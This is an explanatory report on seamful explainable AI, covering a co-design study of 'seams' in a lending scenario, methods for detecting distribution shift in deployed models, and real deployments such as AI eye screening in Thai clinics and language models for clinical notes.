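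Appropriation needs care in regulated work. One loan officer in the study suggested that if hiding applicants' race from the model led to unfair decisions, users could "fiddle with the input to produce fairer decisions". An officer who alters a loan application could be breaking the law, even with good intentions. Chalmers and MacColl's caution about adapting systems where the law requires consistency applies here.

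The three steps also lack an explicit point for deciding what to fix, although Ehsan and colleagues expect teams to fix many of the seams they find and to show users mainly the ones they can't fix. For example, regulation may delay a model update while the bank's policies change. The team should decide what to fix before it chooses seams for the card. For instance, if it requires a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, it may not need to warn Marco about that seam.

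### The co-design study

Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people in individual sessions. The participants were nine AI researchers, four specialists in AI ethics and policy, eight data scientists (four of whom worked on lending), 17 product managers, designers and user researchers, and five loan officers. Just over half were in the United States and the rest were in eight other countries. Only one already knew about seamful design. The team received 258 sign-ups and gave priority to people who described their work in detail, which it took as a sign of motivation, so the participants were probably keener on the subject than an average product team.

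The sessions took place by video call with a shared online whiteboard and lasted 65 minutes on average. Each began with a video about the lending scenario, the idea of a seam and why seams can help users. The facilitators then asked the participant to treat space on the Reflection Card as scarce and include only seams that were worth the space, and worked through a complete example. The participant then took the lead in applying the three steps to the lending scenario, with four sample breakdowns and some sample seams to draw on. In the closing interview, participants applied the idea to their own work and described what had gone well, what was difficult and what they would change.

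The card was intended only for the loan officer. Georgia Tech's *New Strategic Design Approach Focuses on Turning AI Mistakes into User Benefits*, a 2024 news article, suggests that rejected applicants should also be able to use known problems to contest decisions. That may well be right, but applicants need different information than officers do and have much less power to act on it. The study did not look into this.

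The researchers analysed 2,796 minutes of transcribed video using methods from grounded theory, which derives categories from the material instead of a prior hypothesis. One researcher labelled passages, grouped the labels into categories such as "revealing the AI's blind spots", and merged these into broad themes such as "enhancing explainability", with frequent team discussion. This is a reasonable way to learn what people think of a new idea, but it can't establish whether they are right about its effects.

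### What the participants produced

The participants wrote 85 seams and chose to reveal 47 of them. Every participant wrote at least one. This is good evidence that people can learn the basic idea in about an hour with a facilitator's help, but weaker evidence that a team could do it alone, since the participants had just watched someone work through an example.

On average, each person wrote two seams and kept one. Some participants praised the process for preventing "seam bloat", in which designers overwhelm users with too many warnings. But choosing one seam out of two is easy, and a company with several products and dozens of seams would find the choice much harder.

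Of the 47 seams, 35 belonged to the three stages after release, including 23 in the use of outputs, the stage with the most seams. These counts partly reflect the study's design, so they don't establish that three quarters of the seams in real systems arise in deployment. Focus group participants had helped to settle the number of stages, and the researchers assigned three of the six to deployment because they already believed that most seams appear there. An even spread would therefore have put about half the seams in those stages. The scenario also concerned a loan officer using a finished product, which directed attention to how people use its output.

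The most popular breakdown, chosen 17 times, was over-reliance, together with the related problems of automation bias (a tendency to defer to machines) and deskilling. The chart of results contains four breakdowns, the same number the researchers had supplied, so most participants probably picked one from the list. If so, the study tested the second and third steps much more than the first. A real team would have to come up with its own breakdowns, and its most serious mistake might be to miss one.

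The seams vary widely in how useful they would be to a loan officer. A product manager wrote "skewed data" and an industry researcher wrote "data and model drift". Loan officers wrote the seam about conflicting credit reports and another about updated models that may still not comply with policy. The officers' seams are more specific and suggest something to check. Ehsan and colleagues saw no obvious differences between job roles in the number or type of seams, but with only five loan officers, the study could easily have missed a difference. These few quotations are consistent with the idea that users know more about the "reality" side of a seam.

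### Examples from other fields

In the final interview, the facilitators asked each participant for an example from their own field, either a past project or a speculative case. Everyone gave one, in varying depth, and the fields included agriculture, self-driving cars and mental health. Three of these examples show how differently the idea can work.

One participant described an airline whose pricing algorithm went wrong during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its builders had trained it on pre-pandemic data, and it didn't pick up changes in the market as they happened. The participant thought that travel agents who knew this would neither have trusted the prices blindly nor have rejected them altogether. The agents knew about the pandemic but not the date of the algorithm's data, which a single line on a screen could have shown.

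Two industry researchers used the example of the radiotherapy software trained on North American patients. They thought that doctors in South Asia who knew about the training data could resist pressure from their hospitals to accept an American system (contestability) and could adapt its plans to local dosing (appropriation). This information would be safest with doctors who already know how to plan such treatment without the software.

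A product manager described an algorithm for allocating international aid. The team had removed race and other protected categories from the data and expected the results to be fair. But the model used ZIP codes, which can stand in for race, and still discriminated. Knowing about this seam would have explained the bias. It isn't clear what an aid worker could have done about it in an individual case. The better remedy was surely to change the model or stop using it.

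These examples show that people can describe a wide range of failures in terms of seams. Ehsan and colleagues also treat them as evidence that the process transfers easily to other fields, but the participants already knew how the aid and airline projects had failed, which makes the assumption behind each failure easy to spot. In a fair test of anticipation, a team would list seams before release and later compare the list with what went wrong.

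### Limits of the study

Nobody could check the 85 seams, because the lending software in the scenario does not exist. The researchers cannot tell which seams such a product would have had, how many the participants missed, or whether the seams participants chose to reveal mattered more than the ones they hid.

The study also had no comparison group. People who spent the same hour on ordinary brainstorming or a standard checklist of AI harms might have found as many seams. Participants said the process went further than other responsible-AI tools they knew, because those tools leave people with a list of harms and no idea what to do about them. Their complaint is credible because they had experience with such tools, but it does not show that the new process gives better results.

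No participant used a working interface with a Reflection Card in it, and the researchers did not measure any lending decisions. Participants were only predicting that seams would improve understanding or reduce blind acceptance of AI. They made these predictions to the people running the session, after a video had explained why seams are helpful, and one interview question asked what had worked well and why. Participants had several reasons to be polite, so the overwhelmingly enthusiastic published comments are hard to weigh as evidence.

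Ehsan and colleagues rightly say that readers should treat the findings as "formative rather than evaluative". They call for later work on how the process performs over time, how an organisation's resources affect it, and how a seamful approach affects users' experience. They are less careful elsewhere in the paper, writing in the conclusion that they "developed and validated" the process and that the study showed how revealing seams enhances explainability. Ehsan and Riedl later describe the participants as "43 real-world AI users", although only five took part as users of lending software.

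According to a Georgia Tech article, Ehsan was working in 2024 with cybersecurity, healthcare and sales companies that were adopting the process. The article gives no results from those companies.

### What participants wanted to add

Participants found the idea of a seam fairly easy to grasp but at first had trouble phrasing one in a way that would help somebody. Several said that writing down an expectation and a reality solved this. They also expected conflicts within companies over which seams to reveal.

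The first of their three suggestions was to show how much each seam matters. One user researcher wanted to see, for instance, that one seam affects 35% of the AI's decisions and another 10%. This would correct a weakness in ranking seams by their stickers, which would place a seam that serves all three goals but affects one application in a thousand above a seam that serves one goal but affects a third of applications. But a company can't get these percentages from a whiteboard exercise, because calculating them requires data from use.

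The second suggestion was to recommend an action with each seam. Marco can read on the invented card that the software wrongly rejects people with four or five loans, but the card doesn't include a next step. A line such as "send these applications for manual underwriting" would help a junior officer most and would make different officers' decisions more consistent. It would also give users less room to decide for themselves, which is part of what Ehsan and colleagues want seams to support. That loss seems acceptable when the seam is an outdated legal limit.

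The third was a library of seams for the whole organisation, sorted by field, problem and lifecycle stage. Users could flag seams they found helpful. Participants pointed out that technology companies could easily draw entries from the documents where they already record their products' limitations. The people who use the products rarely see these documents, so a library could be a quick improvement even for a company that never ran the full process.

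### Showing colleagues' past decisions

A library of seams depends on someone writing them down. Social Transparency, an earlier proposal by Ehsan and others, instead shows users what their colleagues did with the AI's recommendations. Each recommendation comes with a record of who did what, when and why. Ehsan and Riedl illustrate it with the salesman whose client walked out. With it, he could have seen that more than 65% of his peers had rejected the software's recommended price, and that a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts.

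Such a record can point to a seam that the builders never thought of. If several officers at Nadia's bank had overruled the software and written "the limit is now five", she could have learned about the new rule from them, with no change to the model. The "why" is essential because a rejection rate of 65% suggests that something is wrong but not what, and users may just follow the majority. The record also can't help until at least one person has noticed the problem. If every officer had accepted the software's rejections, the record would have made the outdated limit look more reliable.

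Ehsan and Riedl report a study in which this information helped AI users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare calibrate their trust and contest the AI. *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes adding a fifth question for language models, about which social attributions users make to the model and which are justified.

### Screening out projects before development

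Both approaches assume that the system is worth using. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) help teams judge whether to build a system at all. They argue that most work on responsible AI tries to repair or document existing systems, even though some ideas are unsound before anyone writes any code.

Their "mismatch" is a gap between the performance a team can realistically expect from a model and the performance the task requires, so it is also different from a seam. By performance they mean how well the model does a job that people need done, which can differ greatly from its accuracy in tests. For example, a voicemail transcript is useful even with some wrong words, while a court transcript has to be almost perfect.

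Saxena and colleagues collected 774 examples: 261 cases in which AI had caused harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. They left out deliberate misuse, such as identity theft. Five researchers labelled the factors that seemed to have contributed to failure and met weekly for 12 months to reduce these to seven. Each factor became a grid with three levels on each axis and colours showing the degree of risk.

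| Matrix | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Performance the team can expect | Minimum performance needed to create value |
| Disparate performance | Expected gap in performance between groups | Importance of avoiding such gaps |
| Cost of errors | Performance the team can expect | Severity of the consequences of errors |
| Data quality | Actual quality of the data | How well the task tolerates poor data |
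| Model unobservables | Importance of factors missing from the data | Expected effect of their absence on performance |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors | How well users or the task tolerate errors |
| Error detection and mitigation | Ease of detecting errors | Effort needed to deal with them |

The first three contain the main judgments, and the other four help a team make them. If a project falls in a high-risk area, the team can change or drop the idea, or look for a safer use of the same data.

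One example compares two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment by predicting whether the child will enter foster care within two years. Hello Baby predicts whether a newborn will enter foster care by age three, and the county uses it to offer voluntary support to families. Both rely on public records that are incomplete, often out of date and biased.

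A mistake by the screening tool can contribute to separating a family or leaving a child in danger, so the tool needs excellent performance, which is unlikely with such records. A false alarm from Hello Baby means that a family hears about services it doesn't need, and a family the model misses can still use the services the county offers to everyone. Saxena and colleagues consider Hello Baby a much sounder project because moderate performance is enough for it.

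This comparison is persuasive, but it has the same hindsight problem as the aid and airline examples. When Saxena and colleagues placed the two systems on the grids, both were already in use and the screening tool had attracted heavy criticism. They assessed six systems in three pairs and call the work preliminary. They did not test whether a team that used the grids in advance would have made better choices. They call their approach descriptive rather than prescriptive because they want teams to interpret risk in their own context.

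The screening tool also shows how this aim differs from that of Seamful XAI. Its score concerns the next two years, while welfare workers have to judge whether a child is safe now. A Reflection Card could display this mismatch, and some workers would probably then give the score less weight. Saxena and colleagues see the same mismatch as a reason to doubt that the county should have built the tool. When an error can break up a family, a warning on the screen is a poor substitute for a sound project, and a team that starts by asking which seams to display may never consider cancelling the project.

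However, the matrices would probably not have helped Ahmed. In 2020 the bank's software might have performed well on good data and passed every check, but the regulation changed a year later.

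## Which mismatches can software detect and measure?

Participants in the co-design study wanted a figure for each seam's impact, which a team can only get from a system in use. A monitor, a program that compares recent cases with the model's training data, could provide some of these figures and also find seams that nobody thought of in discussion. It usually has to work without recent labels, which are the correct outputs. For example, a bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

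### Comparing batches of cases

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of cases differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose a bank takes 200 applications from the training data and 200 from last month, and calculates the difference in average income. It then shuffles all 400 together, splits them into two batches of 200 and recalculates the difference, repeating this 999 times. If only 9 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999) = 1%, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Because the spread can change while the average stays the same, many monitors use maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many transformed versions of the inputs and also detects changes in spread or shape.

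*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested such a monitor on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. The monitor detected a shift for patients from nursing homes and for patients under 65, with larger shifts at younger ages. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It gave no alarm when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which measures heart damage, to a more sensitive version. That may have been the right result if the upgrade didn't affect the predictions, but the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that it had no effect.

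Whether a shift is detected also depends on how the data are batched. The researchers found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with the period before it. When they used a moving 14-day window, they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

*Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, reports that updating the Toronto model whenever the monitor detected a shift raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not updating it. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives, so guessing scores 0.5 and the maximum is 1. A gain of 0.44 would mean the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, but Subasri and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.87 for the diagnostic groups they describe. Readers would be unwise to expect a gain that large elsewhere.

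### Scoring a single case

An out-of-distribution score measures how far one case lies from the training data. Nadia can use it to check whether Ahmed's application is unusual, which she can't learn from a shift in last month's applications. A common version of the score, the Mahalanobis distance, is the case's distance from the centre of the training cases, adjusted for how widely they spread in each direction.

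*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tests this distance on three health models, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. For a model that classifies skin lesions, the distance flagged every photograph of a face but only 10% of images from a different collection of skin tumours, on which the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. (The second collection has simpler labels, so the two accuracies are not strictly comparable.) For a lung-sound model, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from another stethoscope, and the distance flagged 46% of them. It flagged 98% of movement data from healthy people imitating Parkinson's disease.

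Generative models can estimate how probable an image is, but these estimates can be misleading when used to detect unfamiliar images. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) recounts earlier findings that one family of these models often gives unfamiliar images higher probabilities than familiar ones, the opposite of what one would expect.

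Ahmed's application would pass any of these checks, because he is a good customer with ordinary figures and the training data contain many applicants with four loans.

### How Detectron works

Not every unfamiliar batch causes errors, so *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents a test for shifts that could make a model unreliable. The method, Detectron, needs the labelled training data, the procedure that trained the model, and a small batch of unlabelled new cases. It trains extra models that must still fit the training data but disagree with the deployed model on the new cases. This is hard when the new cases resemble the training data, which then largely determine the answers, and easier when they do not.

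The steps are:

1. Hold back some labelled cases from the same source as the training data, and record the deployed model's output for each of the N new cases.
2. Train another model of the same type to get the training cases right and to disagree with the deployed model on the new cases. Each disagreement counts 1/(N + 1) as much as a correct answer on a training case. Disagreeing on all N new cases is therefore worth less than one correct answer, so the extra model has no incentive to sacrifice the old data.
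3. Stop training if the extra model's performance on held-back cases falls more than 5% below the deployed model's.
4. Remove the new cases on which the extra model disagreed, and train another on those that remain. Repeat until there are five extra models or no cases left.
5. Calculate the disagreement rate, which is the share of the N new cases on which at least one extra model disagreed.
6. Run the same procedure 100 times on random batches of N held-back cases, to learn how much disagreement arises when nothing has changed.
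7. Raise an alarm if the rate for the new cases is higher than 95% of those 100 rates.

The last step sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%. A second version of Detectron averages the probabilities from all the models and tests whether the averages are more uncertain for the new cases than for held-back cases. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend this version for detecting as many shifts as possible. They tested it on heart disease records from several countries, tissue slides from several hospitals, and a newly collected version of a standard set of everyday photographs. The table shows how often it detected the shift in 100 random batches, and the best result from the existing methods they tried.

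| Data | Method | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best existing method | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Tissue slides | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best existing method | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Everyday photographs | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Best existing method | 33% | 52% | 74% |

Detectron's advantage is clearest with very small batches of medical data. With 10 or 20 photographs, the differences are within the margin of error. All three shifts were known to lower accuracy, so these figures don't show how often Detectron would flag a harmless shift.

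*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, D3M, designed to avoid false alarms when data shifts without harming the model's performance. D3M also removes the need to keep sensitive training data and retrain models during deployment. It samples many plausible versions of a neural network's last layer and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the average prediction. On hospital data from 2018 onwards, where the model's performance had hardly changed, D3M raised few false alarms.

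D3M was less consistent on the heart disease records. With 50 cases, it detected the shift an average of 69% of the time, and the standard deviation between runs was 33 points. Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the Detectron figures they compare it with match those published for a 5% rate, so the comparison probably favors D3M.

### An alarm does not prove harm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, published in October 2026, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues showed how a monitor can react to a change that has no effect on any output. They altered the numbers inside two chest X-ray models, but only in directions that the final layer ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places. A monitor of the internal numbers still raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

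They also distorted the X-rays in 30 ways, for instance by blurring or rotating them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the average output probability best predicted how much worse the models' probability estimates became, but other signals were better predictors for other measures of harm. Both models did poorly on these X-rays even before the distortions, so the percentages may not carry over to a good model. The six tests with unchanged outputs don't depend on the models' quality, and they are a strong reason not to show Nadia every alarm as a seam.

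### Why a changed rule sets off no alarm

These monitors use only the inputs, the model's outputs and old labels. The outputs depend only on the inputs, and the old labels never change. If a regulation changes only which decisions are correct for given inputs, P(Y|X), the inputs and outputs look exactly as they would have under the old rule. The chance of an alarm therefore stays at the false-alarm rate, however many people the bank wrongly rejects. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that covariate shift is the only kind of distribution shift that anyone can identify without labels.

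A new rule may change people's behaviour, and a monitor can detect that change. If more customers take out a fourth loan because the regulation now allows it, a two-sample test could pick up the increase. Detectron probably would not, because the training data include many applicants with four loans and the bank rejected all of them. An extra model could hardly approve such people without getting those old cases wrong. Detectron would therefore classify the increase as harmless, even though it leads the software to make more mistakes.

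Labels help only if they reflect the new rule. If the bank treats its officers' final decisions as correct, and the officers accept the software's rejections, the labels will match those rejections, even the wrong ones. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends combining indirect signals, such as changes in predicted risk, with regular checks on newly collected cases. At the bank, an officer could decide a random sample of applications under the current rules without seeing the software's result. If the outdated limit affects 5% of applications, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one affected application.

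### What only people can report

For the six kinds of seam, a monitor without new labels can do the following:

| Kind of seam | What the monitor could detect | What people must add |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A different mix of applicants | Whether the difference matters for the decision |
| Measurement or data entry | A sudden change in recorded values | The cause, such as a branch entering monthly income |
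| Missing information | Nothing | What is missing and why it matters |
| Prediction target | Nothing | That past approval is not the same as repayment |
| Rules and policy | Nothing, unless behaviour changes too | The new rule and the date it took effect |
| Workflow | Nothing from the inputs | How staff use the output |

Even the first two rows overstate what software can detect. If credit bureaus have always sent conflicting reports, the training data contains conflicting reports too, so comparing it with new data will not reveal the problem.

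Records of what staff do can help with the other rows. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides among the practical warning signs for a deployed model. Software can easily count overrides, but the count, like a record of colleagues' past decisions, helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

### Can people name what has changed?

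When a monitor finds a shift, someone still has to work out what changed. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, tested whether people can do this from examples. They recruited 60 people through university mailing lists and showed them photographs of faces from a training set beside similar photographs from a new set. Some of the new faces had features that the training faces lacked: glasses, smiles and neckties in one task, and hats and facial hair in the other. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes per task and could name up to five differences.

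Nearly everyone noticed the hats, but the other features were much harder:

| Feature | Participants who named it (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Hats | 58 |
| Smiles | 33 |
| Glasses | 26 |
| Facial hair | 15 |
| Neckties | 9 |

The display strongly affected what participants found. Each participant did one task starting from a single suspicious image, shown with its closest matches in both sets, and the other starting from a group of similar images. The software measured similarity with a general-purpose image network for some participants and with a model trained to tell the two sets apart for the others. In the task with smiles, a single starting image with the specially trained model worked best. Thirteen of the 15 people given this combination named smiles, compared with six or seven in the other conditions. False differences averaged about 0.5 per person with this combination, compared with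 1.4 to 1.8 in the others.

These results are moderately encouraging, since the participants had little time and most had never taken a class in AI. But they knew to look for differences, and the study never showed them two sets that were alike. They also needed no special knowledge to recognise a necktie. In a table of loan applications, the equivalent might be a change in how one credit bureau records missed payments, which only someone who works with those reports is likely to recognise.

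### How much does a seam matter?

Once a team has recent labels, it can measure how much a shift reduces a model's accuracy. In an invented example, a lender's model is right for 90% of applicants in group A and 70% in group B. If group A's share of applicants falls from 80% to 40%, the model's overall accuracy falls from 86% to 78%.

- Expected accuracy with the old mix: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.
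- Expected accuracy with the new mix: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%.
- Accuracy the lender observes with the new mix: 72%.

The new mix explains 8 points of the 14-point fall, and the other 6 must come from changes within the groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general formula. In terms of accuracy, with w for each group's share of applicants, a for the model's accuracy on that group, and 0 and 1 for before and after, it is

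change in accuracy = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × a₀ + Σ w₁ × (a₁ − a₀).

The first sum is the effect of the mix (−8 points), and the second is the effect of changes within groups (−6). Singh and colleagues apply the formula to every possible combination of inputs instead of two groups, so the first sum measures covariate shift and the second measures concept shift. With broad groups, the second sum can include both kinds of shift. If group B is the self-employed, for example, the 6 points could come from a new rule or from a larger share of self-employed people with short credit histories.

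The split also depends on the order of calculation. Suppose accuracy stayed at 90% for group A and fell to 60% for group B, which gives the observed 72%. If the lender applies the fall in group B first, with the old mix, accuracy drops only from 86% to 84%, and the change in mix accounts for the other 12 points. If the lender applies the change in mix first, it accounts for 8 points and the fall in group B for 6. A team that publishes such a split should therefore state which order it used.

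Small samples are another problem. If the 72% comes from 100 labelled cases, its standard error is about 4.5 points, so the 6-point remainder could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is 1.4 points.

The effect of a known rule change is easier to measure. In a second invented example, the bank takes 1,000 recent applications, runs them through a copy of the software with the limit set to five, and finds that 50 decisions flip from rejection to approval, so the seam affects 5% of decisions. The bank doesn't need to wait for repayments, because the regulation already determines which limit is correct. This test works only if the limit is a setting that a programmer can change, which it isn't if the model learned the limit from past decisions.

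For Nadia, 5% may be the wrong figure because it is a share of all 1,000 applications. If the software rejected 250 of them, the outdated limit caused 50 of those rejections, or 20%. An officer looking at a rejection should therefore be much more suspicious than a 5% rate would warrant.

### Tracing a fall in accuracy to its causes

Several published methods automate the first calculation and are designed to identify which variables are responsible. They all need labels from both the old and new settings, and each relies on further assumptions.

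Correct outputs for the same inputs can be compared only where those inputs occur in both settings. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore defines a shared population from the overlap. It then splits the change in loss into three parts: the effect of moving from the training inputs to the shared ones, the effect of changes in the correct outputs within the shared population, and the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the new ones. If a bank starts lending to people unlike any of its past customers, the overlap may be too small to show whether the relation between inputs and correct outputs has changed.

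*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) deals with the problem of order with Shapley values, the formula behind SHAP. The possible shifts take the place of the input features, and the method divides the change in performance among them. In the two-group example, averaging over both orders attributes 10 points to the mix and 4 to the changes within groups. The method assumes that the team knows which variables cause which, and that the data include all the relevant variables. The second assumption fails for many seams. At Nadia's bank, the method could show that the correct decision for a given application had changed, but it could not trace the change to the regulation, which no column in the data records.

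Singh and colleagues designed SHIFT to find harm that an average hides, without assuming a known causal structure. The method first tests whether covariate or concept shift has caused a large fall in accuracy for any sizeable subgroup. Experts decide in advance what counts as large and sizeable. If the test finds such a subgroup, SHIFT checks whether a shift in a few variables could explain the fall. It flags every explanation that the data don't rule out, so it may flag many when the dataset is small.

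Researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The model's accuracy was 6.1% lower at a second hospital, but the fall was 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the patients there. Of the 27 input features, SHIFT ranked the number of emergency department visits highest for both covariate and concept shift, which can be a sign that a variable's meaning has changed. The researchers checked the data extraction and found that the two hospitals had extracted this feature differently. After they corrected the difference, SHIFT no longer found a significant fall in accuracy from covariate shift in any subgroup.

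## What have real deployments shown?

Researchers found the mismatch between the two hospitals by comparing records. Nurses in Thailand and therapists in Canada found mismatches while trying to do their jobs with a new AI system. The important questions in each case are what the builders assumed, what was true locally, who knew about the difference, and whether a notice to the user could have led to a better action. Answering the last question takes judgment, because the studies diagnose mismatches and do not test a seamful interface.

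### Eye screening in Thai clinics

People with diabetes can develop diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. In 2020, Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google had developed a deep-learning system that could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes.

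Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how 11 Thai clinics used a deep learning system. Over eight months they visited regularly, interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. They found a conflict between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could produce.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a quality threshold, which protected its accuracy. Nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work.

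Accuracy measured only on the images a system accepts doesn't reveal this problem. If a system rejects 20% of images and grades 90% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct result for only 0.8 × 90% = 72% of all images. The share of patients affected can also be larger than the share of images rejected. If each visit required one usable image of each eye, a 20% rejection rate would affect 20% of patients if their two images always failed together, and 1 − 0.8² = 36% if the failures were independent.

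Slow internet caused further delays because the system processed images on remote servers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds and that connections sometimes failed. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient. Uploading two images should take at most three minutes, so outages, retakes or other delays must have taken more time than ordinary uploads.

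The design of the system and its referral rule implied at least three assumptions that did not hold in these clinics:

| Assumption | What was true locally | What a notice could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Images will resemble the high-quality training scans | Poor light and little time for each patient | Helped a little, if it gave the reason for a rejection and the nurse could correct it |
| The connection is fast enough | Slow uploads and outages | Almost nothing, since everyone in the waiting room could see the delay |
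| A patient with a rejected image can easily see a specialist | A separate trip, on a working day | Warned the patient, but not removed the trip |

The nurses knew about all three. They were frustrated by referrals they thought unnecessary, especially when they believed that a rejected image showed no disease, and some wasted time retaking or editing images. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the burden of referrals. The nurses understood the system's limits well enough to act on them, but had no good way to do so under the study's rules.

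When the system marked an image ungradable, the clinic was, in a sense, already notified that the system could not assess that patient's eye. The harm came from what the rules required after an image was marked this way.

The researchers therefore changed the rule. Eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but it used more of the specialists' scarce time, which the system was supposed to save. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million people. If a fifth of them had an ungradable image, each of the 200 specialists would have 2,700 cases to review. That is a lot of work, but much less than the 13,500 each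 would have if specialists had to read everyone's images.

Other proposed remedies were to adjust the model to handle imperfect images and to train nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases. Training nurses is the closest to seamful design, because it would tell them about the system's limits and allow them to act on that information. Unlike the specialists' review, it also carries the risk that a nurse wrongly dismisses a poor image and leaves a patient with untreated disease.

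The system did help where conditions suited it. Nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede said one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

### What changed after the Thai study

The 2020 findings describe an early deployment. By the time they were published, Google's researchers had begun workshops in which nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists at future sites designed new workflows and looked for likely obstacles. The workshops resembled the first two steps of the Seamful XAI process, which was published two years later, but the participants used what they found to change how the work was done rather than to write notices.

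In a later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) report on 7,651 patients screened in Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for retina specialists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the system found no disease that needed referral, it was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the specialists. The model's judgments in community clinics were therefore about as good as the specialists'. Most of the trouble Beede and colleagues observed came instead before the model made a judgment, when nurses took and uploaded images, or after it had declined to make one.

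The practical obstacles took longer to solve. According to *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a comment in The Lancet Digital Health in April 2022, slow internet and camera problems still had no validated solutions. In 2025, Jackie Wang of Google Thailand announced support for about a million free screenings in poorer communities over ten years, in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*. Thailand has 6 million people with diabetes, and the program would provide around 100,000 screenings a year.

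Evidence from everyday use is also limited. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated Google's algorithm after its deployment at Aravind Eye Hospital and noted that researchers had published little on how such algorithms perform in clinical use. Google's system already had a CE mark, a European clearance that also covers Thailand, when the Thai clinics ran into these difficulties. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) still cautions that regulatory clearance doesn't guarantee that a system is ready for real use.

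### Language models for clinical notes

KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, had long waiting lists and therapists who struggled to keep up with paperwork. It hoped language models could save them time. After each visit, its occupational therapists write a progress note under four headings: subjective, objective, assessment and plan (SOAP). Many start from scratch notes, the bullet points or memory cues they write during the visit. Turning these into a standard format looked like an ideal task for a language model.

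Ten therapists tried a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks and a custom model for another three. The centre's technical team had built the custom model from Llama 3 8B, a small language model, by training it further on thousands of old SOAP notes. Each training example also needed a scratch note. Therapists don't usually save those, which is probably why the team used artificial ones written by a language model.

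Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, interviewed these ten therapists before and after the pilot, and ten other clinicians once each. Some wrote full sentences during a visit, some used shorthand or symbols, and some relied on memory. Their habits depended partly on where they worked. Therapists at the centre often had time to write between appointments. Those in schools moved between classrooms, often observed a whole class rather than treating one child, and did their paperwork in the afternoon. They usually wrote minimal scratch notes, if any.

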